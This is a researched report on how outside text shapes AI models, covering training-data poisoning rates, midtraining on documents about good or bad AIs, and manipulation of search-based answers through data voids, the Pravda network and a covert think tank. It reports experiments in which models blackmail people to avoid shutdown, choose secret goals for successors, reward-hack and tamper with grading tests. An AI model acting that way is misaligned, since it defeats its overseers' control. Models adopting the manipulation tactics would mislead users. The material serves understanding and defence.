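With the 5,000 opposing pages assumed earlier, she would need only about 560 to reach 10%, which might be enough for a model to sometimes mention that beekeepers disagree. A model presumably also needs some minimum number of her pages to learn anything from them, however few pages oppose her.

The assumption that models follow the balance of the text is only approximately true. Krestnikov found that it held for most consistent false rules. In one exception, an 86-million-parameter model gave the right solution 56% of the probability despite equal numbers of right and wrong examples. That false rule changed only the first step of each calculation and left the rest correct. He tested consistent errors only with equal numbers of right and wrong examples, so applying the formula to a 10% minority extends it beyond his measurements.

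All of these figures count pages that reach the training data. At the earlier middle estimate of a 14% chance per page, someone would have to publish about 4,000 pages to get 560 into the corpus. The chance can be much lower for text on other people's sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance for text added to web pages as comments. At that rate, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take about 190,000 attempts.

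Whether a tenfold larger corpus makes the beekeeper's task ten times harder therefore depends on what the developer adds. Ten times as many beekeeping guides, with the same balance of opinion, would raise the number of opposing pages to 50,000, and she would need about 5,600 pages for a 10% probability. Adding code, mathematics or football reports would leave both numbers roughly unchanged. If the developer repeats or rewrites the existing beekeeping pages, the beekeeper's pages multiply at the same rate as the others, provided the selection treats both sides alike.

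## How much text shifts a model's character and behaviour

Getting AI assistants to admit when they are guessing about a sick colony would mean changing a trait, which has taken far more text than changing a single fact or belief. Researchers have changed traits with between 14 million and 5.5 billion tokens of documents about how AIs behave, roughly the length of 100 to 42,000 novels. They used the smaller amounts in a separate stage after pretraining, where an outside author can't normally add text. Later training that agrees with the documents tends to preserve their effect, but a small number of contrary examples can undo most of it.

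### From descriptions of AIs to expectations about the assistant

The idea behind these experiments is that models come to act as text says AIs act. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, applied this idea in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) to the large amount of writing that predicts AIs will deceive people or seize power. If he is right, training on these predictions helps make them come true, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Turner called this effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

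The proposed mechanism starts from the persona selection model, an account cited in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). In this account, pretraining teaches a model many personas, and post-training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. In situations that post-training didn't cover, the model still has to predict what such a character would do. Descriptions of AI systems in the training data serve as evidence for that prediction, so if many documents attribute a disposition to AIs, the model is more likely to predict that the assistant has it too.

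In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved less often when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the name, and had changed the model's expectations about other AIs less.

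### Models trained on different text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The main comparison had four versions:

- one trained on ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI
- one trained on the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data
- one with added documents in which AIs behave badly
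- one with added documents in which AIs behave well

The added documents made up about 1% of both the pretraining and midtraining data, or 5.5 billion tokens in all. Other language models wrote them as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and film plots. Each document described an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it did and why it rejected the alternative.

The test used 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, a model designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. The misaligned action, which the developers wouldn't want, always offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers had documents written for 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

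In further runs, they added the documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The documents made up half of those extra tokens. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices. The last column gives the rate after post-training, in the scenarios with matching documents, when an instruction told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

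| Text about AI | Added tokens | Matching documents, before post-training | Held-out scenarios, before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | none | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | none | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 500 million | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Good AIs, final billion tokens | 500 million | 1% | 1% | 9% |
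| Bad AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 500 million | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad AIs, final billion tokens | 500 million | 74% | 68% | 43% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even though the corpus still contained all the ordinary writing about AI. The filter had found about 46 billion tokens of that writing, nine times as much as the good documents added to pretraining. But much of it competed only weakly with the good documents, because the filter was deliberately broad and caught pages with little about how an AI would behave.

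The results on held-out scenarios are the best evidence that the model learned a tendency and not just the right answers to particular dilemmas. But those scenarios used the same two-option format and covered the same kinds of subject, such as deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues think their documents may have worked so well mainly because they resembled the test.

Personality questionnaires suggest the change was fairly narrow. The good documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly affected broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the darker traits. A model can therefore become much less likely to deceive its developers without becoming, for example, more modest about its knowledge.

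The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples made the model worse. The researchers presented every question with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed would score about 50%. The model trained on ordinary text already scored close to that.

### Why late documents did more

The 500 million tokens added during midtraining had at least as much effect on the model before post-training as 5.5 billion spread over the whole run. The documents made up about 1% of the text in both cases, so concentration can't explain why fewer tokens had as much effect. The model probably forgot less of the midtraining documents because much less text came after them. The final-billion runs don't isolate timing in the same way, because the documents made up half the text in those runs.

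Even 500 million tokens may be more than necessary, because the models' scores usually reached their final level early in midtraining. The late dose also contained only about 250 documents per scenario, while replacing a single belief usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the held-out results show that a document about one scenario can help with the others. The effects of the 2,671 sets of documents therefore partly overlapped.

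After post-training, adding good documents late no longer had an advantage. Models given them throughout training chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, the same rate as models given them at the very end. Models given them in midtraining chose it more often.

Adding the documents about bad AIs late in training pushed the rate well above 50%, and it stayed above the ordinary model's after post-training. Surprisingly, adding them throughout training left the post-trained model better behaved than the ordinary one, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which makes the behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

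That can't be the whole explanation, because much of the improvement came at the start of midtraining, before any post-training and while the model was still training on documents about bad AIs. The researchers didn't expect this and found no obvious error in their setup. They trained only one model per condition, at about $35,000 each, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

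This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that gloomy essays about AI will make AIs worse. Most public writing enters a corpus during general pretraining, and documents included from the start did the least harm. The results for documents added late are less reassuring, because a developer who chose many such essays for midtraining could get a different outcome.

### Smaller doses after pretraining

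Models can also pick up a habit from text that only describes it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an earlier Anthropic experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, studied reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of documents claimed that Claude often does this, and another claimed that it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour.

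The researchers continued training pretrained models on these documents, going through each set three times. The first set contained 150 million tokens and the second 92 million. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. In the largest model, training on the first set nearly doubled the rate of reward hacking, from 4.7% to 9.1%. Training on the second set instead lowered it from 4.7% to 3.5%.

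Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, but weaker effects sometimes survived. In one further experiment, an effect that seemed to have gone still influenced what the models learned next. The researchers first trained the models on helpful answers, which left very little reward-seeking behaviour, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. All the models got worse, but those that had earlier trained on documents describing a reward-hacking Claude sought reward substantially more often than the rest.

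Model spec midtraining uses this deliberately. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a spec, then finetuned them on example conversations. In a small demonstration, they finetuned two models on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model had first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After finetuning, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

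The main experiment used 41 million tokens of documents. In the test, the model acts as a company's email agent, discovers it may be replaced, and can respond by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The documents and conversations together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither worked nearly as well alone. Without the documents, even conversations that included written-out reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

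Explaining the reasons for a rule also helped. With a spec that contained only rules, one of the models misread its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. An essay about guessing should therefore say that an assistant ought to admit uncertainty, and also explain why a confident wrong diagnosis is dangerous.

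Anthropic uses such documents to train its production models. Kutasov and colleagues report that it has applied the methods in their study to every one since Claude Opus 4.5. The documents discuss Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. In one experiment, a model blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down 65% of the time. Training it on a large set of these documents, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate to 19%, even though neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail.

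Example conversations can change behaviour more with less text. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude advise users who faced ethical dilemmas, and trained a model on 3 million tokens of the resulting conversations. This reduced misbehaviour on a related set of tests to around 1%, about the level they had reached with 85 million tokens of conversations that closely resembled the tests. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the blackmail experiment, which had a different starting point, but they suggest why a developer who wants a particular behaviour would rarely rely on documents alone.

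### Stories about good AIs

The most deliberate attempt to supply this kind of text from outside a large developer is a project called Hyperstition, where Aaron Silverbook and his team curated hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AIs. Tice and colleagues thank them as data partners and used the stories in parts of their midtraining experiments. The project gave the stories directly to researchers who wanted them, so the stories didn't have to get past a crawler, a quality classifier or a duplicate filter. This route got them into small research models, which doesn't show that it would get them into a commercial one.

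It's unclear from the acknowledgement which data mixes contained the stories, so the results can't be credited to them. Fiction in general did badly in the experiments, and two mixes did much worse than the article-like documents when the test addressed the model as an AI. One consisted of 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. It had about 880 million tokens, more than the late dose of article-like documents. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity identified only by a special marker.

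The researchers offer several explanations. Novels are mostly plot and scenery, the admirable AI was often a minor character, and a small model may not connect kindness on a river raft with a decision about its successor. The model trained on the second mix did behave better than the model trained on ordinary text when the researchers told it that it was the entity from the stories. It seems to have learned something about that character but not applied it to AI assistants.

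Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. Stories totalling 14 million tokens were enough to reduce misbehaviour significantly. In a later experiment, they added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to their documents about the constitution, and the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories averaged about 2,500 tokens each, not much longer than the beekeeper's essay. Many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation and narrated its reasons and inner state.

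Larger models, or stories that focused on the AI's decisions, could explain some of the difference from Tice and colleagues' results. Neither group tested these explanations separately. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of their stories mattered, and think any stories showing AIs as kind and ethical might have worked.

### When post-training overrides the documents

The strongest reason to doubt that public writing shapes a model's character is that developers train character directly. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values, and that alignment training and training on reasoning tasks matter much more. Its evidence is that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, and not like the Terminator. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning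 towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) adds some support, finding that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the areas the scenarios covered, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure.

Claude 4 is also the best counterexample. In Anthropic's tests, models from that family sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which didn't teach the model how to act when working alone with software tools. In those situations the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, which probably included science fiction about dangerous AIs. On this account, post-training overrides pretraining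 only where it provides relevant examples.

Tice and colleagues' results after post-training fit that account. They trained every model on the same 2.15 million example conversations, then on more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model with good documents throughout still chose the misaligned action far less often than the ordinary model: 9% of the time versus 34% on scenarios with matching documents, and 7% versus 31% on held-out ones. The safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests from users, not with an AI deceiving its developers, so they left the kind of gap that documents can fill.

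Fuller post-training might have closed that gap. Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, which large developers use heavily. They also tested finished models from Ai2 that hadn't been trained on special documents about AI. Given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. Their pretraining also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that models can reach a rate like 9% without such documents.

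OpenAI then tested the approach with its own training methods in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). Baines, Bostock and colleagues summarize the results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). The effects tended to disappear during training on reasoning, and more realistic tests of chat and autonomous work showed no clear improvement. Li, Wichers and colleagues saw a milder version of this in one model, where enough finetuning with written-out reasoning eventually did as well without their documents as with them.

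Baines and colleagues also measured how much contrary training it takes to cancel the documents' effect. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out the work fairly. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. In later cases where the charter required a different crew from the cheapest one, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

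When the researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Those examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, while the documents contained 190 million. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and contrary examples cut this to 46%. Across three models and a wide range of doses, changing the examples mattered more than changing the amount of document text.

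The overridden model could still recite the charter, and it claimed about as often as before that it preferred following rules to making a profit. Similarly, a model might tell the beekeeper that assistants should admit when they are guessing, but still misdiagnose her bees with confidence.

The documents also did not reliably teach rules that the finetuning examples left out. When the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI applying them. In another test, reinforcement learning without written reasoning reduced the documents' effect from 34 percentage points to 8.

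These experiments are also limited because most conditions had one training run, the main setting was a simple invented task, and Baines and colleagues expect large developers to have better methods than theirs. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning and that behaviour kept improving. However, that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents did. The documents did much worse in a harder test, where training rewarded something else.

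### From tokens to novels

At 130,000 tokens per novel, the amounts in these experiments convert as follows.

| Experiment | Tokens of documents | Equivalent in novels |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout training | 5.5 billion | 42,000 |
| Tice and colleagues, late in training | 500 million | 3,800 |
| Baines and colleagues, main experiment | 190 million | 1,500 |
| Hu and colleagues, where most of the change occurred | 59 million | 450 |
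| Li, Wichers and colleagues, combined with example conversations | 41 million | 320 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, smallest set of stories | 14 million | 110 |

If the effect depends on the documents' share of the corpus, these figures are far too low for a large model. One percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus is as much text as more than a million novels. If the effect depends on the number of tokens, 500 million, or 250,000 essays as long as the beekeeper's, might still be enough. Tice and colleagues leave open which of the two applies to traits. The experiments with the smallest doses can't settle it either, because they trained models on the documents in a separate stage instead of mixing them into trillions of tokens of other text.

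A lone author can't write 250,000 essays, but a developer can generate that much text, so the beekeeper's best chance of influencing a trait may be to write something that a developer chooses to use, either directly or as a pattern for synthetic documents. The experiments suggest that she should write about AI assistants by name, because an essay praising beekeepers who admit their doubts may teach a model only about beekeepers. A short article in which an assistant examines photographs of a sick colony, explains that it can't tell two diseases apart and recommends a laboratory test would probably have more influence than a novel in which a wise AI occasionally appears.

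Developers already train assistants to be honest about uncertainty, so her article would mostly encourage behaviour that post-training also encourages. Its effect is therefore more likely to survive post-training, but a model might have learned to mark its guesses about bees as guesses even without the article.

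## Getting a text into the context through search

The beekeeper can change what an assistant with search tells its users without publishing hundreds of pages or getting her writing into the next training corpus. In February 2026, a BBC reporter changed the answers of ChatGPT and Google's AI within a day by putting one invented article on his personal website. It worked because almost no other page covered the subject. If many pages cover hers, her page has to rank near the top of the assistant's searches, which she never sees.

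### The decision to search

An assistant that answers from memory can't use her page. Developers give models written instructions about when to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) shows that these instructions differ substantially between three OpenAI models, in structure and in what should trigger a search.

Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above some search results, also appear more often when a query is phrased as a question. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Rates were much lower for politically sensitive topics. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Google returned an overview for 96% of 3,610 health questions.

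### How assistants rewrite the question

*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) followed the later steps in detail. Every day for 90 days, the researchers put 651 questions about home internet providers and 55 about specialist business software to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They then repeated the home internet questions to see which searches ChatGPT ran and which pages came back. They used small models through programming interfaces (APIs), which can behave differently from the consumer apps. For example, ChatGPT cited two pages per answer in their main dataset, but almost 15 in an audit that used its website and asked different questions. So the exact percentages may not apply to the assistant most people use.

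ChatGPT split each question into about four short queries, which kept only 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user hadn't mentioned to 28%. Gemini wrote about three longer queries that stayed closer to the original. Both wrote new queries every time. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice in one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%.

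When a user asks "How do I check a hive for mites?", the assistant might therefore search for "varroa monitoring methods 2026". The beekeeper can't know the search wording in advance, and she can't learn much from asking an assistant once whether it uses her page.

Models that reason for longer search in several rounds. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), one such model averaged 11.8 queries over 3.2 rounds. Phrases in quotation marks appeared in 1% of its first-round queries and 23% of its later ones. Some of the new search terms probably come from pages the model has already found. Ning, Long and colleagues analysed 14.4 million searches by software agents in *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) and found that 54% of newly added terms had appeared in earlier results. If a bee club's guide to mites mentions the Ellerby count, an assistant that reads the guide might search for the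 method by name and find the beekeeper's essay, even if the user has never heard of the method.

Search can also cross languages more easily than training does. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, two recent ChatGPT models used only English queries for more than two thirds of the Chinese questions, so an English essay could help answer a question asked in Chinese. In contrast, Gaber and colleagues found that facts learned in one language hardly transferred to another.

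### What gets a page into the results

ChatGPT's search returned 26 pages per question on average, and ChatGPT cited three of them in its answer. It never cited a page that the search hadn't returned. How often the search returned a page, and how high it ranked, explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website. Properties of the pages themselves, such as length, headings and how well the text matched the questions, explained 2.8%.

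The ranking depended more on meaning than on shared words, though neither explained much of the order. It also had little in common with ordinary search engine rankings. For the same queries, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were not in Google's top 50 results, although about half came from websites that had some page there. Google's own AI products show a similar but smaller gap. Nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results beside them. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 11,500 queries in which Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini shared few sources. An assistant may therefore miss an essay that ranks well on Google.

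An industry called generative engine optimization sells advice on getting pages cited. The term comes from a 2024 study by Aggarwal and colleagues. According to Chen and Koudas, the researchers rewrote pages to make them more visible in answers drawn from a given set of sources. That design leaves out the search, where most of the competition takes place. Chen and Koudas also cite a later benchmark in which most such methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional search engine optimization still worked.

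They tested the industry's standard advice in two ways. Comparing pages across all websites made every practice look useful. Comparing pages only with others on the same website removed the effect:

| Practice | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
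| Structured data for search engines | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The websites that assistants cite most tend to use these practices more. For example, FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23% in the least-cited quarter. But the most-cited websites also get cited for other reasons.

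Pages that closely matched users' questions were still cited more often when compared with other pages on the same website. Pages whose titles matched the questions better by one standard deviation had 14% more citations, and the same improvement in a page's best-matching paragraph went with 15.5% more. Both figures were around 25% on websites that didn't belong to the companies in question. These are correlations, but they fit how the search works. If the beekeeper wants assistants to find her figure, she should put "How long does an Ellerby count take?" in a title and answer it directly in one paragraph.

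### From the results to the answer

ChatGPT cited 44% of the pages at the top of its list of search results, 12% of those in sixth to tenth place and 3.5% of those in eleventh to twentieth. Pages at the top are cited more partly because the model reads them first. Chen and Koudas gave the model eight real sources, starting the list with each one in turn, and it cited the same source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. Order had no such effect on Gemini's model.

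Among pages with the same rank, ChatGPT was more likely to cite shorter ones and those with more headings. The odds of a citation were 70% lower for Reddit threads than for other pages. A focused article about the Ellerby count would probably be cited more often than a long essay that mentions the method halfway through, or a forum discussion of it.

Cited pages differ in how much they influence an assistant's answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) compared pages with the answers that cited them across 602 prompts, and found that ChatGPT cited fewer sources than Perplexity or Google, but each had more influence on the text. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points out that assistants can also read pages they don't cite. Answers can also include claims that the cited pages don't support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* split the overviews into 98,020 claims and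 found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of them.

What a model learned in training also affects how it uses a page. Chen and Koudas randomly assigned brand names to product descriptions and told the model that the names meant nothing. ChatGPT's model still put the same description in its top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. Changing the publishers' names had a much smaller effect, which is mildly encouraging for an unknown author.

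Whether an answer includes an unknown name depends heavily on whether other people's pages mention it. In the specialist software market, where ChatGPT's model knew few of the companies, the odds that an answer named a company were about 40 times higher when the answer cited an independent page naming that company. For the well-known internet providers, the odds were only about four times higher. Like most of the software companies, the beekeeper's method is unknown to the model, so a mention on a bee club's website could help her in both training and search.

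### Which websites assistants cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked 712 questions about politics, health and the environment on the ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity websites. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations. Wikipedia received the most, about 3.6%, and the government sites among the 25 together received about 8%.

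The other three quarters of the citations went to a very long list of sites, most of which appeared only once or twice. A small website can therefore get cited, but it is unlikely to be cited regularly.

The mix of cited sources also depends on the assistant and the subject. When Chen and Koudas asked about internet providers, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to independent sites, including 13% to Reddit.

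About 16% of the cited pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos could read appeared to be AI-generated. The share was 7% for ChatGPT and 28% for Copilot. The true figures may be higher, because their detection tool missed about a third of the articles in a test set from websites known for machine-written text. These citations show that assistants don't reliably screen out AI-generated text, though such text isn't necessarily false.

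### One invented article

BBC reporter Thomas Germain's article "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" claimed that he had eaten 7.5 hot dogs to win an event in South Dakota that never took place. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that his website gets little traffic, yet Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude did not present the claim as true, and the other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke until Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire.

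Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* explains why one page was enough. Google's data showed essentially no searches for the subject, so nobody had a reason to write about it. This left a complete data void, in which Germain's page had no competition in the search results and the models had no earlier knowledge that could contradict it.

That advantage can disappear quickly. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published her own article claiming first place at a later contest, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. Germain thinks this was because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was false. Unlike his page, hers had to compete with several others on the subject.

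Gizmodo later found that the answers had changed. Google no longer named any journalist, and ChatGPT, when pressed, called the story misleading or humorous and linked to Germain's page along with later coverage. The companies might have corrected these answers deliberately, or coverage of the hoax might have supplied accurate pages where there had been none. Any deliberate fix was probably narrow, because Google's overview was still repeating another ranking Germain had invented, of traffic police who hula-hoop, when the Scientific American interviewer looked it up.

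The same weakness affects more serious questions if they are specific enough. Gizmodo reports that AI results for "best hair transplant clinics in Turkey" ranked some companies highly and drew directly on those companies' press releases. Independent comparisons of clinics in one country may be scarce, even though hair transplants are not an obscure subject.

Unlike Germain's claim, the beekeeper's is true. Her position is otherwise the same as Germain's when someone asks about the Ellerby count by name, but not when someone asks which way a hive should face.

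### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to fill search results with one side's claims is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. The sites take their material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). According to the AI Incident Database, a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, cites a count of 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, in dozens of languages. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder found that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is one reason researchers suspect the articles are meant for machines.

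NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported in March 2025 that they had repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) and many other outlets repeated NewsGuard's figure.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower numbers. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Overall, 8% referred to a Pravda site, and nearly all of those came from Copilot. Only four answers (1%) used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

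The references came only from narrow questions:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers that referred to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, where reliable pages are scarce, explain the references better than deliberate "grooming" of chatbots. They expected successful grooming to show up across all types of question. But a campaign that works through search would also succeed mainly in data voids, so finding the references there doesn't rule out deliberate targeting, and they acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information, although Sadeghi co-wrote the NewsGuard report. The two sides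 mostly disagree about how often chatbots repeat the claims and what the network's owners intend.

The test was small, took place on one day and covered four chatbots that their developers have since replaced. Still, it suggests that publishing millions of articles helps the network mostly on the narrow questions those articles match. The articles did not help it on subjects that reputable outlets had covered. Neither audit shows whether the articles also entered the models' training data.

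### How many users see such answers

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that gave "LLM grooming" its name, tried to estimate how many people are affected. In American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the figure for the European Union is at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine per month. The calculation has four parts:

1. For each country, it multiplies the population by the share of people who say they use chatbots for news.
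2. It multiplies that by Ukraine's share of interest in the news, estimated from Google searches.
3. It converts visits to answers, using the average number of prompts per visit to a chatbot.
4. It assumes that about 18% of the answers are Russian-influenced.

The project calls the result a conservative baseline, mainly because the calculation assumes that each person visits a chatbot for news only once a month. That assumption probably makes the figure too low, but the 18% could make it too high. The 18% comes from an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation of chatbots that surface Russian state media, described in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). A rate measured on researchers' questions may not hold for the questions ordinary users ask. The project also describes the 18% first as a share of answers and later as a share of cited sources, which are different measures.

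The total is proportional to this rate. The estimate implies about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine per month. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 8% of answers, and at that rate the total would be about 224,000. In 1% of answers, those links supported a false claim, which would give a total of about 28,000. These rates cover a narrower set of sources, so they don't correct the estimate. But a single figure for exposure doesn't distinguish answers that mention a Russian site to debunk it from answers that repeat its claims.

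### The Hanover Institute

A more recent campaign produced far less text but seems to have aimed it at chatbots. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank, but an advertising firm called Piro runs it and Israel pays for it, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. The Guardian found that the institute published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to Gizmodo. 404 Media believes AI wrote most of them, but Gizmodo couldn't confirm this.

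Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* found that many of the titles are questions a user might type, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?", and that none of the reports names an author. US records filed in August 2026 describe the articles as part of a $100,000 campaign. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Israeli government has paid Piro $900,000 for its work as a whole. One of the reports, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), appears in a filing to the US register of foreign agents on 7 August.

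None of this coverage includes a before-and-after measurement of chatbots' answers. The site's question-style titles match the one page feature that Chen and Koudas found to help consistently. But the war in Gaza is the opposite of a data void, and the site has to compete with years of reporting from news organisations, governments and aid agencies. Any effect is most likely to appear in answers to very specific questions that few others have addressed.

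An earlier campaign for Israel also lacks evidence of results. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes nine websites whose creators tested them on an AI platform they had built. Success on that platform doesn't show that ChatGPT or Gemini would use the sites.

### What search companies do about manipulation

Google changed its spam policy in May 2026, after the BBC's investigation, to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, according to Google, the change only clarifies rules it already enforced. PPC Land notes that a year earlier, search specialists had already found AI Overviews citing articles in which companies ranked themselves first.

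Google's policy also prohibits producing large numbers of unoriginal pages to manipulate rankings, republishing other sites' content without adding anything, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. The Pravda network, which copies material across 150 sites, seems to fit that description closely. Automated systems and human reviewers look for violations, and sites that break the rules can rank lower or disappear from the results. Google updates its detection software from time to time, and the latest update finished in June 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*.

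Other measures target individual answers or the people producing the text. Gizmodo reports that in January 2026 Google withdrew some overviews for liver-related searches after The Guardian found inaccurate health information in them. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had promoted a supposed research centre called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI said that posts from the individual accounts had few views, although some Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

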